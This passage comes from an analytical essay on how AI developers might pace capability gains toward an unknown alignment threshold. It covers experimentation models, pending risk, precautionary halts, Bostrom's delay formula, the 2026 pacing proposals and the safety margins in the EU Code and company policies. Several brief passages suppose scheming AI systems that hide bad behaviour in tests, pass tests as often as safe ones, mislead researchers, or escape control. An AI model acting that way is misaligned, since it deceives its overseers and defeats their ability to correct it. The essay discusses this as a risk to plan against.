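The right step size depends on what the user already has. In Diekert's worked example, the benefit is the square root of the amount used. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the user values next year's benefit at 90% of this year's. A user with no safe supply should go straight to 3.7, accepting a 37% risk of ruin. A user with a safe supply of 2 should go to about 3.6, with a 20% risk, and a user with a safe supply of 4 should stay there. By the same reasoning, a developer whose systems are already very useful should be less willing to gamble on better ones. Diekert also finds that several users sharing the reservoir without cooperating usually take too large a step.

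The result doesn't mean that everyone who advances gradually is making a mistake, since users who can't take a large step have to take several small ones. Diekert thinks the policy in Lemoine and Traeger's model is gradual partly because an economy can't replace its capital all at once. AI developers have similar limits on computing power and research, and if those limits are why they raise capability gradually, their pace isn't evidence of caution.

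The argument for "now or never" also holds only if nothing useful happens while the user waits. In AI, researchers may improve alignment, which raises the ceiling, or learn more about where the ceiling is. Such research can give a developer a good reason to wait this year and take a step next year, but it would be an equally good reason to wait and then take one large step.

### When small steps help

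Diekert's result no longer holds if developers can detect warning signs before they cross the ceiling. Suppose a system shows warning signs when it is within 1 point of its ceiling, and developers notice them 80% of the time. A developer who moves one point at a time and stops at the first warning has one chance to notice the signs before any crossing, so the risk of crossing on the way to 5 falls from 50% to 10%. If the developer instead checks once at 0 and then jumps to 5, the risk is still 42%.

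Diekert left early warning signals for future work. Developers sometimes see bad behaviour in tests that might serve as a warning, but a scheming system would try to hide it. Developers would also have to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop, which Challenger's managers failed to do with the damaged seals.

Small steps can also help if going far over the ceiling does more harm than going slightly over it. In the example, a single jump to 5 overshoots the ceiling by 2.5 points on average when it fails. With steps of one point, the average overshoot is half a point, provided the developer notices the crossing and stops. The chance of failure is 50% either way, but if the harm is proportional to the overshoot, small steps reduce the expected harm to a fifth of that from the single jump.

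Diekert found that repeated steps are worthwhile only if the loss grows steeply enough with the overshoot. With AI, the loss may well grow this way over part of the range of overshoots. People might still be able to contain a system that is slightly too capable for its alignment, but not one that is far too capable. Once a system is beyond containment, a larger overshoot may add little to the loss.

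It also matters whether people can undo a crossing. In *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014) studied a manager who repeatedly sets a pollution level and can repair the damage, at a cost, after crossing an unknown limit. The manager can therefore use what a failed experiment teaches. If 3 was safe and 4 was not, the manager can return to 3 knowing that the limit lies between them, whereas after a failed jump from 0 to 5 it could be anywhere in that range.

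Developers can do something similar as long as they can withdraw a model and restore an earlier one. A handover weakens this ability, because the AI systems are then mostly responsible for finding out what went wrong.

### When no level is completely safe

In the models above, a level that has caused no harm so far will cause none later. Other economists use hazard-rate models, in which the catastrophe has some chance of occurring in each period. That chance may depend on the present level, but having survived at that level before doesn't reduce it. As Li and colleagues explain, a level that was safe in the past may cause a collapse when outside conditions are worse.

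A constant risk of this kind accumulates with each generation of AI systems, so stopping at the present level would not make a developer safe. The developer would have to reduce capability or improve alignment until the risk per generation fell, ideally to zero. Diekert objects to models in which catastrophe becomes certain in the long run even if people stop extracting or polluting altogether, and thinks it more realistic that people can avoid catastrophe by staying at or below a level already reached.

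For AI, both descriptions could be partly right. A lineage may have a real ceiling, but a system below it can still encounter a situation nobody tested.

In a model of a fishery, Li and colleagues find that a risk of collapse that depends on the size of the fish stock can justify catching fewer fish, while a constant risk that nobody can change, like that of an asteroid strike, does not. Later work shows that both conclusions depend on how people value their catch, but the distinction is useful. A developer who treats AI catastrophe as a fixed background risk will see less reason for restraint than one who thinks the risk depends on their next step.

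### Pending risk

The discussion so far has assumed that a developer who crosses the ceiling finds out at once. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, studied what happens when the harm comes later. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, but the skater can still turn back before the ice breaks, and the damage depends on how far from the shore the skater is when it does. In the model, the planner can't observe the crack.

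Pending risk is the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has yet occurred. Liski and Salanié call it the "legacy of the past". In their terms, models with an unknown threshold and immediate harm set this probability to zero, while hazard-rate models in effect set it to 100%. Most real situations lie between these extremes.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a step in capability has crossed the ceiling, and that each later generation has a 50% chance of revealing a crossing that has not yet been noticed. Suppose the developer then holds capability constant, so that each system builds a successor no more capable than itself. Out of 100 developers in this position, 20 have crossed the ceiling. After one generation, 10 of those 20 have seen something go wrong. Of the 90 developers who have seen nothing go wrong, 10 have crossed the ceiling, so the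 pending risk is about 11%. After three generations with no sign of trouble, it is 3%.

In general, if the step had a probability *p* of crossing the ceiling and a crossing shows itself with probability *d* per generation, the pending risk after *n* quiet generations is

*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ].

Now suppose that the developer takes another step after every quiet generation, each with a 20% chance of crossing the ceiling if earlier steps haven't. Each step adds new risk before the old risk has faded, so the pending risk builds up towards 40% just after a step and 25% after the quiet generation that follows. If the developer waits three quiet generations between steps, the pending risk settles at about 23% just after a step and falls below 4% before the next. Liski and Salanié note that, for the same reason, a rapid recent increase leaves more pending risk than an equal increase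 long ago.

Waiting doesn't change whether the developer has already crossed the ceiling. A generation without visible problems is only evidence that they haven't, and that evidence is useful if it can affect what they do next.

The calculation also assumes that a crossing is equally likely to become apparent in every generation. Liski and Salanié make a similar assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, but it may be badly wrong for AI. In the earlier example of two lineages, one starting just above the threshold and one just below it, tests could not reliably tell them apart until the ninth generation. If no crossing could become apparent before then, eight generations with no sign of one would leave the pending risk at 20%. And if a fifth of crossings became apparent only when it was too late, the pending risk would not fall below about 5%, however long the developer waited.

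### More caution or less

Liski and Salanié show that a high pending risk can call for either more or less caution, depending on how much it helps to retreat before the catastrophe arrives.

Their two theorems compare what we can call the exploring level and the bracing level. The exploring level is where a planner would stop experimenting if they knew that nothing had been triggered so far. The bracing level is what they would aim for if they knew that a catastrophe was on its way.

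If the exploring level is below the bracing level, retreat does relatively little to limit the damage. Under the first theorem, a planner who starts below both levels should keep going up, never retreat, and level off somewhere between them. The final level is higher when the pending risk at the stopping point is higher. The planner thinks the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and takes the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism.

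If the bracing level is below the exploring level, the damage depends heavily on where the planner is when the catastrophe arrives. According to the second theorem, a planner who has not yet passed the exploring level should eventually settle there, and one who has passed it should settle at the highest level reached so far. This holds as long as the best plan doesn't make a catastrophe certain or reach the level that would be best if there were no danger. If the pending risk is high enough, the planner should retreat before moving to that final level. A higher pending risk makes the retreat longer or deeper in the paper's examples, but doesn't change where the planner ends up.

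This is why an experiment can stop and later resume. During the retreat the planner triggers nothing new, and each quiet period makes it less likely that earlier steps triggered something that has yet to appear. Once that risk is low enough, the planner goes back up. In one of Liski and Salanié's simulations of a pandemic, the government imposes a complete lockdown, gradually relaxes it as the health system holds up, and finally lets infections return to their starting level. Tankov (2025) reached a related result for climate policy. When people can detect only imperfectly whether they have passed a tipping point, the best policy alternates between strong and weak periods as their perception of the risk changes.

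Diekert argued that a delay doesn't change the rule of experimenting once or never. But in his model the loss is total no matter what people do before it arrives, so they gain nothing by retreating and have no reason to go down and come back up.

The condition that determines the stopping point in the first theorem shows why pending risk can matter in either direction. Apart from a discount for the delay, the expected cost of one more unit is

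(1 − *π*) × *h* × *D* + *π* × *D*′,

where *π* is the pending risk, *h* is the chance that the extra unit triggers a catastrophe if nothing has done so yet, *D* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *D*′ is how much worse the extra unit makes a catastrophe that is already on its way. Suppose that *h* is 10% and *D* is 100. With no pending risk, the extra unit costs 10. With a pending risk of 50%, it costs only 6 if *D*′ is 2, but 20 if *D*′ is 30. A higher pending risk therefore favours caution whenever *D*′ is greater than *h* × *D*.

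For an AI developer, *D*′ is the additional harm from building a more capable successor when the lineage has already gone wrong. *D*′ is probably large while people can still shut the systems down, because the next generation may be the one they can't shut down. If the loss is certain to be total, *D*′ is zero and the fatalist is right that stopping would save nothing. But the developer would have to be quite sure of this to justify continuing. Someone who thinks *D*′ is equally likely to be 0 or 30 should use the average, 15, which is still more than 10. Fatalism is also convenient for a developer who gets most of the benefits of continuing and bears little of the loss.

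### How long to watch one generation before building the next

The answer depends mainly on how quickly a crossing would become detectable. The figures below are for a step that had a 20% chance of crossing the ceiling.

| Chance that a crossing shows itself, per generation | Pending risk after one quiet generation | After three | Quiet generations needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 0.02% | 2 |
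| 50% | 11% | 3% | 5 |
| 10% | 18% | 15% | 31 |

If researchers raise the chance of noticing a crossing in each generation from 10% to 50%, they can wait 5 generations instead of 31. When detection is poor, a short wait does little to rule out a crossing, so a developer's report of three generations without trouble is almost uninformative unless it includes how likely they were to notice any.

The developer also has to choose observations that could reveal the fault. Months of using a single system may reveal faults that appear in unusual situations, but even years of use might reveal very little about faults that grow only when one system builds another. To detect those, the developer would have to let the lineage continue at constant capability, as in the example, and compare later generations with the first. This carries some risk, because a lineage that has already crossed the ceiling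 may drift further from what the developer wanted during the test.

Taking smaller steps shortens the wait after each step but lengthens the total wait. Suppose the developer divides the step with a 20% risk of crossing the ceiling into four steps of about 5.4% each, with the same total risk. If they have a 50% chance of detecting a crossing in each generation, they must go three generations without detecting one after each step to bring the pending risk below 1%. That takes 12 generations in total, compared with 5 for the single step. However, the smaller steps give them a good chance of noticing a crossing while the system is only slightly over the ceiling. This is worth the extra time if they can still contain such a system or restore an earlier one. If they can't do either, noticing the crossing early may not help them much.

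## Precautionary halts

A halt is a deliberate stop in development or in a handover. Proposed halts for AI range from ten days to forever, and a developer who watches one generation before building the next has in effect called a short one. People usually propose halts because nobody knows where the threshold is, so stopping seems safer than going on. Stopping may be safer, but that depends on what people do during the halt and on what would end it.

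### How a halt ends

Some halts last a fixed time. In November 2026, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

Other halts end when someone meets a condition. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who argued for a basin of attraction in 2017, now wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that developers test each new model before using it internally, either for a set number of days or until they meet some condition.

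A few proposed halts have no end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI under a treaty of unlimited duration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the two still seem to want people to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, after a very long delay.

A halt can also combine a date with a condition. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

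Bostrom describes two ways in which a temporary halt could become permanent. First, people give much more weight to a downside when it is imminent, so they may postpone the launch each time its date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Second, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to gain from waiting a few decades, because others with the same reason to wait replace them before those decades have passed. Bostrom expects competition to prevent a permanent halt in most cases, but worries about one if a single developer or an international body controls the timing.

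### The precautionary principle

The best-known argument for stopping under ignorance is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version that the United Nations adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a much stronger version, which *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) summarises as a rule that people should refrain from actions with irreversible long-term consequences unless there is proof that these will not harm future generations.

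Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a developer with no estimate of T cannot reject a precaution just because nobody has shown that T is above A. But the principle applies only to cost-effective measures, so the developer still has to decide whether to halt and for how long. The decision depends, as under the British rule on reasonably practicable precautions, on how likely T is to lie in the range that the extra work would cover.

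The strong version gives a definite answer. Nobody can prove that T is below A, so nobody may hand over until somebody can.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because precautions also create risks. A developer who halts cannot prove that the halt is harmless. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, and advanced AI might prevent many of them. A halt might also let less careful rivals take the lead. If the strong version covers harm from any source, it prohibits both the handover and the halt.

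A defender of halts could reply that a developer can end a halt next year but may never be able to undo a handover. This reply is good for short halts but weakens as the halt gets longer, because deaths that AI could have prevented are irreversible too. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so his objection leaves room for some planning based on the worst case.

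In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out when it is reasonable to plan for the worst case. He adopted John Rawls's three conditions for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic, so that far-fetched fears cannot block everything.

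Most of Gardiner's conditions fit a developer who has no estimate of T. There are no reliable probabilities, a takeover by misaligned AI is unacceptable, and failure counts as realistic because enough informed people take very high thresholds seriously. The condition about gains is doubtful, because a halt by one developer guarantees little if others continue, and people may care a great deal about what they would give up. A halt of a few months only postpones the benefits of more advanced AI, though someone with a fatal illness might object even to that, while an endless halt gives up those benefits altogether. The conditions therefore fit best when a halt is short and every developer who could build such a system takes part.

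### Caution near an unseen tipping point

Guillouet and Martimort tried to derive something like the precautionary principle from ordinary economic reasoning. In their model, people choose at each moment how much of a polluting activity to carry out. They benefit from it, but the pollution accumulates and never falls. A catastrophe that would end all benefits can strike at any time. It becomes permanently more likely once the accumulated pollution passes a tipping point, but nobody can observe when that happens.

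The best plan depends on the amount of pollution and on how likely people think it is that they have already crossed the threshold. Guillouet and Martimort track this belief with a ratio, the probability of having survived so far divided by what that probability would have been if nobody had crossed the threshold. The ratio starts at 1 and falls over time. When it is low, people have less reason to hold back, because restraint probably can no longer keep the danger low. Liski and Salanié called a similar attitude fatalism.

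The model then replaces the single planner with a long line of decision-makers with the same aims. Each is in charge only for a moment and bases decisions on the current amount of pollution. If they can observe what their predecessors did, they can follow the best plan. When one pollutes more than planned, the successors realise that they are more likely to have crossed the tipping point, so they pollute more too.

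If decision-makers cannot observe such departures from the plan, they continue to think that the tipping point is probably still ahead. To avoid reaching it, everyone pollutes less than the best plan calls for. Low pollution makes an early crossing less likely, which gives the next decision-maker a reason to be cautious too. People in this model are cautious because they are optimistic that there is still a safe state to protect. In Guillouet and Martimort's simulations, the extra caution does little harm, and pollution differs from the best plan mainly in the early period.

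AI development has something in common with this line of decision-makers, since a later team may not know what shortcuts an earlier one took. But the result doesn't help much if a developer knows nothing about T, because the people in the model know the tipping point's probability distribution, including an upper bound on it.

Their caution also means slowing down, not stopping. If they knew exactly where the tipping point was, they would reduce the activity as they approached it, but never below a certain fraction of the level they would choose if they had no influence on the danger. That fraction is

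√(λ₀/λ₁),

where λ₀ is the yearly rate of catastrophe before the tipping point plus the rate at which people discount the future, and λ₁ is the same sum after it. With a discount rate of 3% and catastrophe rates of 1% and 13%, the fraction is √(4/16), or one half.

People in the model keep going because they get nothing if they stop. An AI developer who halts at the present level of capability still has the benefits of existing systems, much as farmers could keep using a river at a rate the fish had already survived. A complete halt may therefore make more sense for AI than it does in the model.

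### What a halt has to achieve

Suppose a developer halts because T might be higher than A. Sixty days later, the system is the same and nobody has learned anything about T. The argument for halting is as strong as it was on the first day, so a developer who accepted it then should halt again.

A halt adds margin only if people use the time to raise A, tighten the upper bound on T, or reduce how much alignment the next step requires. For example, suppose A is 80, and T is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90 and rises by one point for each point of added capability.

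| What people achieve during the halt | Chance that A falls short afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| They raise A to 82 | 20% |
| They show that T is at most 85 | 14% |
| They redesign the handover for a system 4 points less capable | 15% |

The length of a halt should depend on how quickly people make this kind of progress. If research raises A by one point a month, reducing the risk from 25% to 10% takes six months. A 60-day halt would reduce it only to 20%, and there is no particular reason to stop there.

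A halt can also reduce the margin. Developers might stop training new models but keep improving their algorithms and computers, then make a larger jump when they resume. If A has risen by 3 points but the next system is 5 points more capable than it would otherwise have been, the margin has shrunk by 2 points. Bostrom lists such a jump among the ways a pause could backfire. Another is that a pause may come too early, seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help.

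Some benefits of a halt do not increase the safety margin. A quiet period lowers the pending risk from earlier steps, but it doesn't show that the next step is safe. Governments might also use the time to negotiate an agreement. That would improve the alternatives to a handover, and so justify waiting for a better system, but it would not bring the present system closer to the threshold.

### What evidence could end a halt

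If nobody can learn the required threshold T, a halt that lasts until T is known will never end. A workable condition for ending the halt has to refer to something people can observe.

The simplest condition is a target for A, such as a score of 90 on agreed tests. Developers can tell whether they have reached it, within the limits of the tests, but they still have to explain why 90 is enough.

Evidence that puts an upper bound on T, such as a proof or the small-model experiments described earlier, would be more useful. Even an imperfect bound would give the developer a reason to resume that it lacked when the halt began.

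Developers could also show that they can catch mistakes. They might plant faults in a lineage of AI systems, check whether an independent team finds them within one generation, and practise restoring an earlier system. This could justify a limited step in which people still correct the systems, though it would not locate the required threshold, T. It would do less to justify a full handover, after which AI systems do most of the correcting.

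Bostrom models a developer who uses test results to decide when to launch. At first, seven levels of catastrophic risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Just before the first test, the developer puts the average risk at 40%. This estimate falls to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, which a fixed-length halt does not allow.

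This works because, in the model, riskier systems fail more often. If a scheming system passes as often as a safe one, a pass leaves the estimate at 40%. Bostrom's developer also knows how the chance of failing a test relates to the chance of catastrophe. A real developer who knew that would already know a good deal about T.

Without decisive evidence, the outcome depends on what the developer does by default. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and prevent anyone from building existentially dangerous systems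 until people know with high confidence how to make them safe. If the required threshold stays unknown, a developer might never stop under Amodei's rule or never resume under Lifland's. Lifland does allow for resuming slowly if negotiations with China fail, but not because the systems would be safer by then.

Bostrom thinks that allowing deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that regulators could find it hard to specify the standards precisely enough. It would help to write the standards down before the halt begins, since people under pressure tend to relax them, as NASA did with cracked turbine blades. A fixed date for reviewing the evidence would guard against endless postponement.

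### Bostrom's case against a long delay

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately with a risk *x* of catastrophe therefore increases life expectancy if

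(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If people can also wait while safety work reduces the risk, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the risk today, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The risk falls at rate *r*, which is about 0.105 if the risk drops by 10% a year. If the result is zero or negative, launching at once is best.

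| Risk today | Best delay if risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk of extinction is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best under the formula to launch immediately, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it is best under the formula to wait until the risk is about 19%, however high it was at first.

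Bostrom also considers safety research whose pace changes over time. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have one, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their research. Bostrom expects several weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

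A late pause lets researchers study the most relevant system, but it depends on their ability to contain it. If building the system or using it inside the company is enough to lose control, the pause comes too late. A scheming system could also mislead researchers who rely on its help.

Critics of the paper object that its assumptions determine its answer. If only existing people count, human extinction is no worse than everyone now alive dying earlier than they otherwise would. But many people want their descendants to live and humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for their relatives may roughly cancel out, since people care about their ageing parents as well as their children. Beyond that, his calculations give no weight to humanity's survival.

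Suppose that for each person now alive, the survival of later generations is worth as much as 14,000 years of life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk for launching now instead of never then falls from 97% to 9%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 39. Changing the assumed length of life after a successful launch has much less effect. Raising it from 1,400 years to a million shortens the 9.4-year delay only to 9.1 years.

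Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best when future generations count, as he showed in 2003. He leaves that analysis for later work and says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

The formula requires today's risk, which is a further problem for a developer with no estimate of T. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the developer can say only that today's risk is between 20% and 80%, the recommended delay could be anything from 8 months to 14 years.

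### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a halt of a particular length.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model and adopted the 14-day wait. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The table compares these measures with the proposals by annawang and Bostrom.

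| Halt | What stops | Length | How the proposer chose the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To allow time for better security and alignment, with an extension if progress is unsatisfactory |
| Anthropic's wait | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days | As an experiment and a "first small step" |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | The same, across the industry | 60 to 90 days at first | As a starting point that a government agency could increase |
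| annawang's proposed wait | Internal use of a new model, except for safety testing | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | As a minimum that grows because some faults in more capable models take longer to find |
| Bostrom's late pause | Full deployment | Often months or a few years | By weighing safety progress against deaths and other costs of waiting |

None of these lengths is based on an estimate of T. Although Bostrom calculates his, he takes the risk of catastrophe as given.

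The AI Futures Project has estimated how much Amodei's measures would slow AI progress. Lifland reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept applying it to new models. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the median delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement to a model.

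*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits would not gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

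These figures measure how long the halts postpone capabilities, not how much margin they add. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects that include alignment. If 100 of them spent six weeks on alignment, they would do more than 11 person-years of work. That could raise A noticeably even if the halt delayed dangerous capabilities by only three days. A one-year delay in which nobody worked on alignment or the threshold would add no margin.

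The 14-day wait applies only to capabilities research, so Anthropic can use a new model for alignment research immediately. As a test period, two weeks may be too short to reveal some faults. According to annawang, faults that take longer to find include those that appear in large groups of AI agents, during long tasks or in systems with memory.

Amodei also proposed a conditional halt. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes a call to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". If T rises point for point with capability, requiring A to rise just as fast would keep the margin from shrinking, and regulators could apply this rule without knowing T. But if A is already 10 points below T, it would stay 10 points below.

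Häggström thinks these measures are far too weak and wants AI development to stop. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had described Amodei's September proposal as slowing to about 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading the November details. He calculates that even if there are six more generations before people lose control, waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days.

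The comparison fits the earlier result that small steps towards an unseen limit can be as dangerous in total as one large step. Slowing down helps if the driver can see far enough ahead to brake, and stopping helps while the car stays still. To drive on, the driver needs to find out where the edge is or choose another route.

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, and doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. They disagree partly about how quickly alignment research can advance. Developers could collect evidence on that during even a short halt by setting research targets beforehand and publishing how many they met.

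## Margins in current AI rules and company policies

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a margin in time. Most other promises now in force concern capability. A developer names a level of ability that would be dangerous without better safeguards and promises to act when a model reaches it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies committed to defining such levels. The companies call them thresholds, but "limit" is clearer because they concern what a model can do, not how well aligned it must be.

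### The safety margin in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Signing the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have obligations under this chapter.

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a company that signs to explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each major risk, the company defines tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then applies these criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for changes in the risk, such as a model gaining abilities after the assessment, for errors in the assessment, such as tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and for safeguards that are circumvented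 or switched off. The Code also lists the accuracy of similar past assessments as something to consider, so a company that has often underestimated its models should use a larger margin.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, release or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the company must fix the problem before proceeding, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

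Measure 7.2 requires the company to document its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must include details of the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. The second requirement may be more useful, because the company must state in advance what would show that it was wrong.

The Code sets no size or formula for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. Suppose a company sets a limit of 70 on a capability scale. Its tests may miss up to 5 points of ability, and better tools may add up to 6 points after the assessment. If the company adds the two allowances, it should act at a measured score of 59. If it treats them as independent random errors, the combined allowance is √(5² + 6²), or about 8 points, and it can wait until 62. Adding them seems safer here, since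 better tools nearly always increase ability, but a company could defend either figure as appropriate.

A reason to leave the number out is that companies choose their own tests and tiers, so 10 points on one scale may mean much less than 10 points on another. But without a number, the AI Office has to judge each margin with little to compare it to.

### Halfway to expert level

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a more definite margin, with limits set well below human-expert level, for instance halfway. It argues that estimates of both risk and how well safeguards work are uncertain, so a limit needs room for both to be wrong. It recommends "good, not perfect" limits that err on the side of safety while data are scarce, because the aim is to prevent severe harm rather than respond to it.

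A company could apply this rule without knowing exactly where the danger begins, as long as it begins above the halfway point. The company would still need a test on which half the expert score is a meaningful level of ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a test of practical knowledge in virology. Experts score about 22%, so the halfway point would be 11%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 30%, and by April 2026 the best models scored about 52%. GPT-4o would therefore have exceeded an 11% limit, although a controlled study found that language models of that generation did not significantly improve people's plans for biological attacks. This is partly because an attacker also needs laboratory skills and materials, which the test does not measure.

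Greenblatt expects the first system in a handover to need roughly the ability of top human researchers, so the rule's limit of half that ability would prohibit the handover. That position is coherent, but it amounts to a halt, and a company would have to justify it as one.

### Company limits on automated AI research

The limits most relevant to handover are those on AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, defines this limit by the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. If normal progress multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9 each year, doubled progress multiplies them by 81 in a year. Anterola and colleagues compare Anthropic's wording with that of two other companies.

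| Policy | When a model or the pace of progress reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly due in large part to automation; or its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Use of the model has made AI progress accelerate substantially from historical rates |
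| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The model produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |

None of these definitions includes a buffer, such as an instruction to act at 1.5 times the normal rate. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured limits with lighter requirements. The doubling could itself be seen as an early warning, since AI research at twice the normal speed is not necessarily dangerous. The margin would then be the distance between doubled progress and the point of danger, and nobody knows how large that is.

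Anthropic's definition includes a margin in time, because the company can act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen. Companies have also gained some margin by putting the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" level for biological and chemical risks, but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's lower limit for biological and chemical weapons. This approach protects against inconclusive tests, but not against a test that wrongly clears a model.

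The time between assessments matters too, because a model can exceed a limit between them. Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it promises a separate analysis within 30 days of that determination. The EU Code normally requires a company to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months.

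Six months may be too long at the current pace. On a composite index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gained another 16 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. At that rate, a 16-point margin would last less than five months.

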